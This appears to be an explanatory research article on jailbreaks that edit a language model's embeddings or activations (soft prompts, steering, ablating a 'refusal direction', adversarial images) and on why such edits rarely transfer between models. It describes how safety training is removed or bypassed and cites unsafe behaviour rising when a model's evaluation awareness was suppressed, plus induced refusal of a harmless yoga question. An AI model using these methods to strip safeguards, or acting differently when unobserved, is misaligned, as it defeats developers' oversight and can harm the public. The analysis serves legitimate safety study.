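# Jailbreaks that edit a model's embeddings or activations: their shared limits and when they transfer to other models

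## What does it mean to attack a model through its embeddings or activations?

A jailbreak is a way of getting a language model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Most jailbreaks change the text of the request, for example by rewording it, wrapping it in a story or appending a string of odd characters. A smaller group changes the numbers the model computes with instead. A language model first turns text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and does all its later computation on them. An attacker with access to these vectors can change them directly rather than search for words that have the same effect.

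*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack on a model's embeddings or activations a representation-space attack, in contrast to a data-space attack, which changes only the input that all models share, such as the text of a prompt. A representation-space attack usually needs access to the model's internals, which users of a chat service do not have. It also changes vectors that belong to one model, so an edit that works on that model may have no effect on another.

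### From a prompt to an answer

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table gives each token a vector, called its embedding, which is usually several thousand numbers long. The embedding then passes through a stack of layers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as making two additions to the vector at each position. An attention block adds information from the current and earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a calculation on that position alone. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token position is an activation, or hidden state.

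After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Whether an answer opens with "Sure" or "I'm sorry" therefore depends on a single vector at the end of the prompt.

A model trained only on internet text has little tendency to refuse requests. Developers usually add this tendency in two steps, which *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes. They first train the model further on tasks phrased as instructions, then use reinforcement learning to push it towards answers human raters prefer. The simplest way to train refusal in particular is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in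 which making about 5% of the examples refusals was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, measured the change by training three open models from their base versions. Before training, a judge counted Llama-3.1-8B's answers as unsafe for 65.5% of 420 harmful prompts, some plain and some disguised. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, this fell to 1.2%, but the model's refusals of harmless prompts that look dangerous rose from 6.0% to 34.4%.

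OpenAI has since moved away from this all-or-nothing pattern. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier training sorted prompts into ones to answer and ones to refuse, while GPT-5's training scores the safety of the answer. GPT-5 can therefore give a general reply and leave out the dangerous detail. Research on editing embeddings and activations has mostly measured the older behaviour of plain refusal.

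Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request, but it has much less effect on the knowledge the model would use to answer. This makes attacks on the model's internals possible, because an attacker who suppresses the refusal does not have to teach the model anything.

### Where the change enters

A model's embedding table has one row for each token, so ordinary text can only produce the vectors in that table. The space around those vectors is continuous, and almost all of it corresponds to no text. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) used that space harmlessly, to adapt a model to a new task. It placed a short sequence of learned vectors, called a soft prompt, before the prompt's own embeddings and kept the model's weights (the parameters set during training) fixed.

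*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) proposed the same kind of change as a threat to open models. It noted that most security research had ignored this threat because commercial services accept only natural language. A follow-up by the same group, *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), reported that attacks on embeddings could overcome the safety training of several open models of the Llama 2 generation with little computation. It also used the attacks to test whether models still held facts that developers had supposedly made them forget, and recovered such facts.

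An attacker can also alter the activations, deeper in the model, while it is running. Steering adds a chosen vector to them. Nguyen and colleagues write it as h′ = h + αv, where h is the original activation, v is the vector and α is a number that sets how far to push and in which direction along v. Directional ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction. Interpretability researchers use both operations to find out what a direction in a model does, but they can also be used to jailbreak it.

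Arditi and colleagues prove that an edit to the weights can have exactly the same effect as ablation. The residual stream is a sum of contributions, so if no part of the model can add anything along a direction, the sum has no component along it. Unlike ablation, the edit needs no intervention when the model runs, so someone can save the edited weights and share them as an ordinary model. Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers also changes its weights, but through further training and without first choosing a direction.

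The remaining method uses images. A vision-language model (VLM) has an image encoder, a language model and, in many designs, a projector that maps image features into the language model's embedding space. LLaVA, an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix as its projector. In the version of LLaVA that *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes, the encoder divides a picture into 576 patches, and each patch becomes a vector of the same length as a word's embedding. The language model receives these vectors joined to the text embeddings. Because the image vectors need not match any row in the embedding table, a picture with carefully chosen pixels can give the language model an input that no sentence could produce. In June 2023, both Carlini and colleagues and *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak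 Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) showed that such pictures could get past safety training.

It is debatable whether an image jailbreak counts as an attack on a model's embeddings or activations. Gupta and colleagues count text as the shared data of a VLM and treat an image as closer to a disturbance of its activations, comparing it to an implant in a human brain. But an image file is also shared data, because any VLM will accept the same pixels. I think images are best described as a borderline case, since the attacker delivers an ordinary file but its effect depends on a particular model's encoder and projector.

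Text jailbreaks don't allow such continuous changes. An attacker can only replace one token with another, which makes the search harder. In mid-2023, Carlini and colleagues found that automatic text attacks often failed even when the researchers had made sure that a working input existed. They guessed that better text attacks would come. A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported automatically generated text that worked across many requests and transferred to commercial chatbots.

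That result also shows why the usual labels can mislead. Security papers call an attack black-box if the attacker only sends inputs and reads outputs, and white-box if the attacker has the model's weights and internal states, which is the access *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) assumes. Zou's team needed white-box access to open models to find their text, but anyone could then paste it into a chat window. A soft prompt or an ablation needs internal access both to create the change and to apply it.

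### What removing a direction does

To illustrate ablation in two dimensions, suppose that each of a model's activations consists of two numbers instead of several thousand. At some point in the network, the average activation is (5, 5) for prompts the model refuses and (2, 1) for prompts it answers. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives the toy model's refusal direction, r = (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1 that points from the answered prompts towards the refused ones.

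Take the activation (5, 5). Its extent along r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so the part of it that lies along r is 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). Subtract that part and (0.8, −0.6) remains. In symbols, with r·x for the extent of x along r:

x′ = x − (r·x) r

The remainder is perpendicular to r, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0. The other average, (2, 1), has an extent of 2 along r, so subtracting (1.2, 1.6) again leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two averages are now the same point, so any later layer that distinguished them by their position along r can no longer do so.

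Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation removes each activation's own component along the direction. In the same example, subtracting (3, 4) from every activation moves (5, 5) to (2, 1), where the answered prompts were. It also moves (2, 1) to (−1, −3), where neither group was before.

In the toy example, the two averages differ only along r, because r was built from them. Individual prompts also differ in many other ways, and ablation leaves every difference at right angles to r intact, so a model with 4,000 dimensions keeps 3,999 of them. This is why an edit can preserve most of a model's abilities, and also why refusal can persist if another direction carries it. Whether one does has been disputed since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different categories of refusal.

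Arditi and colleagues reported a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Testing the effect of adding the direction matters because removing it might stop refusals just by damaging the model, but random damage seems unlikely to produce fluent refusals of harmless requests.

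They called the work an existence proof, warned that it might not extend to larger or proprietary models, and said that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Those 13 models now belong to an older generation, but *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same addition and projection to the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same base model in three different ways, on largely the same prompts, and got three different refusal directions, each of which had moved away from the base model's direction.

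### Success, universality and transfer

Papers in this field report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a judge, commonly another model, counts as answered. For one comparison, Arditi and colleagues ran 159 requests from a public benchmark and used the benchmark's own classifier as the judge. An attack success rate means little without the rate for the unaltered model. Before safety training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.5% with no changes to its internals, so an attack that raised the trained model to that rate would only have returned it to its starting point. The rate also depends on how attempts are counted. One measure in *Soft Prompt Threats* treats a request as answered if any of several attempts succeeds, which can only raise the rate compared with a single attempt.

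An attack is universal if it works on many requests to the same model. Schwinn and colleagues distinguish individual attacks, each fit to a single request, from universal attacks, which they fit to many requests at once and then test on requests they didn't use for fitting. In their experiments, universal attacks also worked on the unseen requests. Directional ablation is meant to be universal, since it removes the same direction whatever the prompt.

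An attack transfers if it works on a model it was not made for. Universality, which means that an attack works on new requests, is not evidence of transfer, because those requests still pass through the same embedding table and layers, while a new model has its own. Schwinn and colleagues wrote in 2023 that changes to token embeddings could not transfer directly because of this difference between models.

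Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example of an attack that is universal but not transferable in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They made images to attack 30 open VLMs, targeting one model at a time. Every image worked on its target model across varied harmful requests, so each was universal in the sense above. The images had no effect on the other VLMs in that experiment, even those that shared an image encoder or a language model with the target. Partial transfer appeared only in separate tests between near-copies, such as a model and a slightly later checkpoint of itself.

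## Who can carry out such an attack, and on which systems?

An attacker must control the computer that runs a model to change its embeddings or activations. Users of a chat service lack this control because the model runs on the provider's servers. They can send text, but the service gives them no way to submit a vector in place of a word or to subtract a direction from the activations partway through the model.

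An attacker usually can't get around this by working out the vectors on an open model, translating them into words and typing the words into the chat window. This is true even if the service runs exactly the same model, because the vectors have no equivalent in words.

### From vectors back to words

Optimisation can move a vector anywhere in the space between token embeddings, so the result need not match any token. Replacing each optimised vector with the embedding of the nearest token produces text, but Schwinn and colleagues found in 2024, as others had before them, that this text did not work as an attack.

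Research on a harmless use of soft prompts helps to explain why. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) trained soft prompts to give a model the skills that another version of it had gained from further reinforcement learning. In each of the six models examined, 84% to 100% of the learned vectors were still closer to their starting token than to any other. Yet in five of the models the vectors had moved far from that token, with a median cosine similarity to it of only 0.25 to 0.34 (a value of 1 means two vectors point the same way). Most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so a vector can move far from one token without coming close to another. Rounding these vectors to their nearest tokens would give back almost the same tokens that training began with.

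In the sixth model, a version of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS, training barely changed the vectors' direction, but they still had a large effect. The paper measured this effect with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability and grows as their predictions differ more. The soft prompt reduced the model's divergence from the further-trained model by 86.8%, from 0.225 to 0.030. Before training, the same vectors reduced it by 2%, and rounding the trained vectors would probably leave a reduction little larger than that.

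This soft prompt mainly made the model check its intermediate results while solving maths problems. Two written instructions to check its work closed only 2.1% and 1.6% of the gap, barely more than the 1.1% closed by a neutral instruction to read the problem carefully. The researchers wrote these instructions by hand and did not search for better wording, so other wording might close more of the gap.

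*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) offers an explanation for the difference. A model learns its ordinary embeddings to predict all kinds of text, so each one carries little information about any particular task. Optimising a soft prompt packs as much information as possible about one task into each vector.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, in principle, prompts almost surely cannot reproduce the activations that steering produces. A model can read only finitely many prompts up to its maximum length, so text can produce only finitely many activations, and the rest of the space is unreachable by prompting. Their proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from an ordinary prompt as a function of the model's weights. The distance is zero if the two activations match. The function is real-analytic,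 meaning that a power series describes it around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which it is not zero, so in a randomly initialised model, almost surely no prompt produces the steered activation. They rely on earlier work to extend this result to trained models.

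The result also covers steering vectors made by subtracting one average activation from another, a method researchers use to find a refusal direction. If someone designs a vector so that the steered activations match a prompt's at one token, the two almost surely differ again at the next. Mishra and colleagues therefore warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could have the same effect.

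Their proof rules out identical activations, building on a theorem that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation. But prompts can produce the same behaviour without identical activations. Two paraphrases of a question, for example, often get the same answer. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, found that text could almost fully reproduce a steering vector's effect when the vector made the model answer in German, but less fully when it suppressed refusal. A successful edit therefore does not show whether any prompt would work, so researchers have to test prompts separately.

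### Open, hosted and third-party models

Anyone who can run an open-weight model has all the access these attacks need. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a hosted model can monitor its use, filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model. The developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. Refusal training stays in the model, but AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse it easily.

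Developers have not always tested for these attacks before releasing a model. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that Meta mentions no attacks on weights or activations in its published accounts of safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

Only the provider of a hosted model, or someone who steals its weights, has this access. Providers can use it for their own tests. Mishra and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude 4.5, in which the model gave almost no unsafe responses under standard conditions. When Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's awareness that it was being evaluated, unsafe behaviour increased, reaching 8% in one trial. This result shows how the model can behave after a change that no customer could make.

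Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. Che and colleagues count such models as exposed, together with open and leaked ones, and cite a 2023 experiment in which as few as ten training examples jailbroke GPT-3.5. But these customers still can't choose a direction or see an activation. They supply examples, which the provider can inspect, and the provider's software changes the weights. An attacker also can't convert an edit made on an open model into one for a hosted model, because the known conversion methods need activations from both.

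Schwinn and colleagues describe a less direct route to hosted models. They used an embedding attack to make a Llama 2 model write jailbreaks in ordinary language, which the unaltered model generally refused to do. Some of these jailbreaks worked. They conclude that embedding attacks have "the potential" to transfer to proprietary models, but their main experiments did not include one. An attacker could carry over only the text to a hosted model, as with the jailbreaks of Zou and colleagues.

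Images are the main exception to the access limit, because many hosted models accept them. Each colour value of a pixel usually has 256 possible levels, so an attacker can adjust a picture in fine steps. Schwinn and colleagues noted in 2023 that audio inputs create a similar opening. But an attacker normally needs a model's internals to work out which pixels to change, and the internals of hosted models are out of reach. The attacker therefore has to make the picture on an open model and rely on the attack transferring to the hosted one. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, transfer mostly failed even between open models.

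A company that runs a model from files supplied by a third party faces a different risk, because someone could have edited the weights before the company received them. The company can detect such a change by comparing the files with a cryptographic fingerprint that the original developer published.

### What the edits add to fine-tuning

Anyone who can edit an open model's activations can also fine-tune the model. The additional risk from the edits therefore depends on whether they take fewer resources or work better than fine-tuning, and by how much.

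In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues compared the resources that different attacks need, using models that are now old. An embedding attack on a single request took a little over a second of computing time on average, while four methods that search for text took between about 3.5 and 37 minutes. They also compared a single soft prompt, meant to work on every request, with fine-tuning the model. On Llama 2, the soft prompt reached the fine-tuned model's success rate on new requests in about a fifth as many optimisation steps. It also needed less memory and no examples of harmful answers.

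This comparison covers one model and one way of fine-tuning it, so the exact ratio may differ for other models or fine-tuning methods. The saving matters more to a researcher who wants to repeat the test on many models than to an attacker, who can fine-tune a model once and use it for any number of requests.

Che and colleagues show how much an attacker gains from having a model's weights. They used eight unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B, then tried to recover it with five text attacks and six attacks on activations or weights. On four-option multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing scores 0.25, the original model scored 0.70 and the treated models scored between 0.24 and 0.32. The best text attack on each model brought the score to between 0.27 and 0.39. The best attack on activations or weights brought it to between 0.57 and 0.71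 for seven of the eight methods.

Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning was especially effective at restoring the knowledge and could undo the unlearning within 16 steps. Some of their fine-tuning used biology papers, so the models may have learned part of the material afresh. The experiment also tests the recovery of lost knowledge, whereas a model that refuses a request usually still has the knowledge to answer it. Still, the results don't show any weakness in fine-tuning that would lead an attacker to edit embeddings or activations instead.

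Many attackers would not need to alter a model themselves. For their tests of refusal, Che and colleagues downloaded a public copy of Llama 3 that someone had already fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its cyber tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusal.

For current open models, edits to embeddings and activations seem to add little risk beyond what fine-tuning creates. They would matter more if developers learned to make open models resist fine-tuning, because an attacker might still be able to change the activations. One of the eight unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested was designed to resist tampering. It held the best attack to a score of 0.36, but the treated model often had difficulty producing fluent text.

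### How far open models trail closed ones

The access limit offers less protection when open models are close in capability to the best hosted ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's running list of its research, *Open-weight models*, gives an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

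The lag appears to be longer in cybersecurity, where misuse is a particular concern. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, using the earlier GLM-5.2, and six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025. Because the two organisations use different tests, comparing their figures does not show whether the lag grew between July and October. AISI also cautioned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large gains in cyber capability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

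Many individuals lack the hardware to run the largest open models, which delays access further, but not by much. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems within a year.

Attackers can therefore remove the refusals from models that are only months behind the best hosted ones, and those models can already do serious harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A provider could restrict or withdraw a hosted model with that ability, but Z.ai cannot recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

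## Why should an edit tuned to one model fail on another?

Someone who has made an edit for one open model may want to reuse it on others. Gupta and colleagues argue mathematically that this will usually fail, even if the models behave identically. Their proof concerns a system much simpler than a language model, so its relevance depends on how well real models match the proof's assumptions.

### Two networks with the same outputs

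Take a network, A, that works in two stages. It turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), which corresponds to an activation. It then multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a single output:

f(x) = w·φ(x)

The list of weights, w, is called the readout. In a jailbreak, f(x) could measure how strongly a model favours answering a request over refusing it. An attack's harm would then be how much it raises f(x).

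Network B computes the same function but uses different numbers to do so. Its activations are Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix. Multiplying by Q turns one list of H numbers into another, and multiplying by Q⁻¹ turns it back. B's readout is Qᵀw, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped. When B applies its readout to its activation, the matrices cancel:

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·(QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x)

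A and B therefore give the same output for every input, so an attacker who alters the input does the same harm to both.

Now suppose that the attacker leaves the input alone and adds a vector δ to the activation. This raises A's output by w·δ. B has a different readout, so the same vector raises B's output by

(Qᵀw)·δ = w·(Qδ)

Q no longer cancels, because the attacker added δ in A's coordinates without converting it to B's. The converted edit would be Q⁻¹δ, which the attacker can't calculate without knowing Q.

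For a two-dimensional example, let A's readout be (1, 0), so its output is the first number of its activation, and let Q be a rotation by 60 degrees. If A's activation for some input is (2, 1), its output is 2. B's activation for that input is about (1.87, −1.23) and its readout is about (0.5, −0.87), which also gives 2. If a rewording of the input moves A's activation to (3, 1), both outputs rise to 3. If the attacker instead adds δ = (1, 0) to each model's activation, A's output rises to 3 but B's only to 2.5. B's output would have stayed at 2 with a 90-degree rotation and fallen to 1 with a 180-degree rotation, making B less likely to answer.

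An edit δ does equal harm to both networks if w·(Qδ) = w·δ. Gupta and colleagues require wᵀQ = wᵀ, which means that A and B have the same readout. This is too strict, because the readouts must match only if every possible δ is to do equal harm. In the example with the 90-degree rotation, the edit (1, 0) has no effect on B, but the edit (1, −1), which combines a step along A's readout with a step along B's, raises both outputs by 1. In 4,096 dimensions, the edits that affect both networks equally fill a space of at least 4,095 dimensions. But to find one deliberately, an attacker needs to know B's readout, and could then attack B directly.

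*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper, proposes that geometric alignment between models determines whether such attacks transfer. The derivation requires less than full alignment, because an edit along w would still have its full effect on B even if Q rotated every direction perpendicular to w.

### How much of the effect survives

If an attacker can add only a vector of limited length, the best choice for attacking A is one that points along A's readout, as (1, 0) did in the example. Gupta and colleagues define the transfer ratio, R, as the harm an edit does to B divided by the harm it does to A. If Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, it leaves lengths unchanged. For the best edit on A, the ratio is then

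R = w·(Qw) / |w|² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. The rotations by 60, 90 and 180 degrees give ratios of 0.5, 0 and −1.

In two dimensions, a random rotation gives a ratio with an absolute value of at least 0.5 two-thirds of the time, but ratios that large are very rare in thousands of dimensions. If every rotation is equally likely, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction, so R has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random unit vector. Each direction is as likely as its opposite, so the mean of R is 0. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1 and have the same distribution, so each averages 1/H. Since the mean of R is 0, this average is also its variance, and its standard deviation is 1/√H.

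Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B both have activations of 4,096 numbers. At that width, the standard deviation of R is 1/64, or about 0.016, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is about 0.012. An edit that raised A's output by 100 would therefore typically move B's output by about 1, in either direction. Gupta and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability that R is at least t in size:

2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

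For t = 0.1 and H = 4,096, this gives about 3 in a billion.

The paper's formulas give R an average size of approximately √(2/(πH)), so it falls in proportion to 1/√H as the number of dimensions grows. This decline is much slower than the paper suggests when it states that the "magnitude of harm falls exponentially". Only the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially. The table applies both formulas to the three language model widths in the paper's experiments.

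| Width (H) | Example models | Average size of R | Upper limit on the chance that R is at least 0.1 in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.018 | 7 in 100,000 |
| 4,096 | Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B | 0.012 | 3 in a billion |
| 5,120 | Qwen3-14B, Llama-2-13B | 0.011 | 15 in a trillion |

Doubling the width from 2,048 to 4,096 reduces the average effect by only 29%, but lowers the upper bound on the probability of strong transfer by a factor of about 28,000.

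These figures apply to edits that add a vector. Directional ablation would transfer even less. Suppose someone ablates A's refusal direction in B, and R is the cosine between that direction and B's own refusal direction. The gap between B's average activations for refused and answered prompts, measured along B's refusal direction, then shrinks by a fraction R². The average of R² is 1/H, so at a width H of 4,096 the gap shrinks by about 0.02% on average.

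### Why a stronger edit is no cure

An attacker could try to make up for a small R by using a longer edit. If R is 0.016, an edit 64 times as long has the full intended effect on B. But R is just as likely to be −0.016, and then the longer edit pushes B equally far towards refusal. An attacker who can run B could test both signs, but with that much access it would be easier to make a new edit for B.

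The longer edit can also have side effects. When R is 0.016, the edit is almost at right angles to B's readout. This doesn't matter in the two-stage network, whose output depends on only one direction. But a language model uses many other directions to represent things like the topic and grammar of a sentence, and an edit 64 times as long would disturb those.

Much smaller increases can ruin a model's answers, even with a vector made for that model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested this by adding vectors at 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B. All 313 answers passed a coherence threshold at strength 1, but only 63 passed at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. *Steering at the Source* (2026) also found that stronger steering made text less coherent, and that scores for knowledge and fluency did not predict this loss of coherence. According to *Towards Understanding Steering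 Strength* (2026), people still choose steering strength by ad hoc tuning.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, describe it as widely accepted that an altered input that one classifier misclassifies with high confidence is more likely to fool another. If two models respond to an altered input in similar ways, a larger alteration tends to push both towards the same error. But when Gupta and colleagues made larger changes to the activations of image classifiers, the attacks became stronger on the original classifier without transferring any better.

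### How closely real models fit the assumptions

Anyone can take an existing language model and make a second one that differs from it only by a rotation. *ARO* (2026) explains that rotating a transformer's embeddings, all its layers and its output stage together leaves its outputs exactly the same, and almost all current language models are transformers.

The rotation cancels inside each block. A block multiplies the residual stream by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it back to the stream. If the stream is rotated, an adjusted input matrix can undo the rotation, so the nonlinear function receives the same numbers as before. An adjusted output matrix then rotates the result to match the stream. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models with 4-bit numbers, relies on this property and credits the theorem behind it to Ashkboos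 and colleagues.

Most models also rescale the residual stream before each block. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by a measure of its length, a length that a rotation does not change. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the vector's numbers. That subtraction treats one direction differently from the rest, so *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model using LayerNorm has to be rewritten in RMSNorm form first.

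Someone could therefore make a twin of an open model that answers every prompt identically, but the original's steering vectors would almost certainly fail on it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that scrambling the weights this way might serve as a defence. It would stop people from reusing a published vector on the twin, but anyone with the twin's weights could calculate a new one.

Rotating a model's internal coordinates does not change its predictions, so training for better predictions does not push two separately developed models toward the same coordinates. Such models are not just rotated copies of each other, however. They learn from overlapping text with similar methods, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they may differ by more than a random rotation. Fine-tuned versions of one model are an exception because they start from the same weights. Gupta and colleagues found average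 cosine similarities above 0.9 between the activations of such versions, but below 0.05 between those of separately developed models.

A similarity below 0.05 is consistent with a random rotation, but also with two models whose activations have nothing in common. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, found that models have a good deal in common. They compare models to two maps of a city with different conventions for north, which place a landmark at different points on the page but show the same way from one landmark to another. They standardised the activations of 19 language models and fitted one rotation to each pair. The step from one concept to another, such as from cat to dog, then pointed in nearly the same direction in both models, with an average cosine of 0.91. For untrained networks, the agreement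 between steps was close to zero.

A refusal direction is also a step between two points, from the average answered prompt to the average refused one. The result from Shang and colleagues suggests that two models can learn similar things even though their coordinates differ. However, they tested everyday concepts rather than refusal, so their result does not show that refusal directions would match after a rotation.

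The relation between two models' activations may also involve stretching. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two models assign exactly the same probabilities to every next token, then under a mild condition an invertible matrix converts one model's final activations into the other's. This matrix is the Q of the two-network argument, except that it need not preserve lengths. If B's activations are much shorter than A's, an edit of ordinary size for A is very large for B, and R can exceed 1. The edit's direction still matches B's readout only by chance.

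The theorem is less relevant to real models because their predictions agree only roughly. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily close even when no matrix converts one model's activations into the other's. The two-network argument does not apply to such a pair as it stands, because there is no Q. The formula for R therefore cannot predict how often real edits will fail, though attackers gain no new reason to expect transfer.

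The assumption of a linear readout is easier to relax. A language model applies many more nonlinear layers after an edit to an early layer, but Demontis and colleagues derived a similar ratio for small changes to the inputs of nonlinear models. The effect of such a change depends on the model's gradient, the direction in which the attacker's objective rises fastest. A transferred attack's effect, as a share of that of the best attack made directly on the target, is the cosine between the two models' gradients. The same calculation works for activations in two models of equal width.

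The ratio then varies across prompts because the gradients do. The approximation also holds only if the change is small or the model's response is close to linear, and an edit large enough to stop a refusal may meet neither condition. A cosine near zero therefore suggests little transfer, but does not rule it out for a large edit.

An edit can be applied unchanged only to a model of the same width. Llama-3.2-1B uses vectors of 2,048 numbers and Qwen3-8B uses vectors of 4,096, which can't be added together, so an attacker must convert an edit from one before trying it on the other. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes how to widen a transformer without changing its outputs, so two models can differ in width and still behave identically. Gupta and colleagues tested transfer between language models only within groups of equal width.

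### If models become more alike

Gupta and colleagues suggest that their conclusion might stop holding if large models' internal representations are converging, because a single edit might eventually work on all of them. They take the idea of convergence from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), who propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they have different training data or process different kinds of input. Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one.

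One measure of agreement between two models is how many nearest neighbours they share for each item in a dataset. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks shared more neighbours with each other. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models about which pictures and captions were similar.

Convergence as Huh and colleagues define it would not make edits transfer. They measure similarity through inner products between activations within one model, and a rotation Q leaves these unchanged: (Qa)·(Qb) = a·b. If network B's activations are network A's rotated by Q, the two networks have identical inner products and share every neighbour. They have converged completely by this measure, yet an edit made for A still has almost no effect on B. The argument against transfer would weaken only if models also converged on the same coordinates.

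Gupta and colleagues found the same difference in real models. Besides cosine similarity, they calculated centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score of how similarly two models arrange the same set of inputs. Some pairs of separately developed language models had a CKA as high as 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, but the average cosine similarity between their activations was below 0.05.

Huh and colleagues also cite evidence that the weights of models with the same architecture often converge, except for the order of their units. Reordering is one of the operations that Q can represent. If two models store the same features in different positions, an edit tuned to one model will change different features in the other.

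Researchers still disagree about whether representations are converging even in this looser sense. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the width and depth of models can inflate similarity scores. After correcting for this, it found little evidence that different models arrange inputs similarly overall, though they still placed the same inputs close together. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that better language models' representations were more similar to those of vision models, but this trend became much weaker when the test set grew from 1,024 items to about a million. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates similarity in which inputs are neighbours from similarity in how far apart they are.

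In the most recent review, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues attribute much of the dispute to differences in how strict the measures are. Two models can share neighbours, which is among the weaker kinds of agreement, without agreeing on distances. Shi and colleagues also argue that the correction in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* can remove a real trend, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

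The measures Shi and colleagues compare all depend on inner products within each model, so none can detect whether two models use the same coordinates. A better test would compare unrotated activations from separately developed models of equal width and check whether their cosine similarity rises with model size. Gupta and colleagues leave the effect of size to future work. Convergence without shared coordinates could still help an attacker who has activations from both models, because a simple conversion from one model's activations to the other's would be more accurate.

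## What happens when the same edit is tried on other language models?

If the two-network argument is right, an edit made on one model will have almost no effect on a separately trained one. Gupta and colleagues tested this by making edits on one model, the source, and applying them unchanged to others, the targets. They started with image classifiers, which are small enough to train many times, so they could compare networks that differ in only one respect.

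### Classifiers that differ only in their random seed

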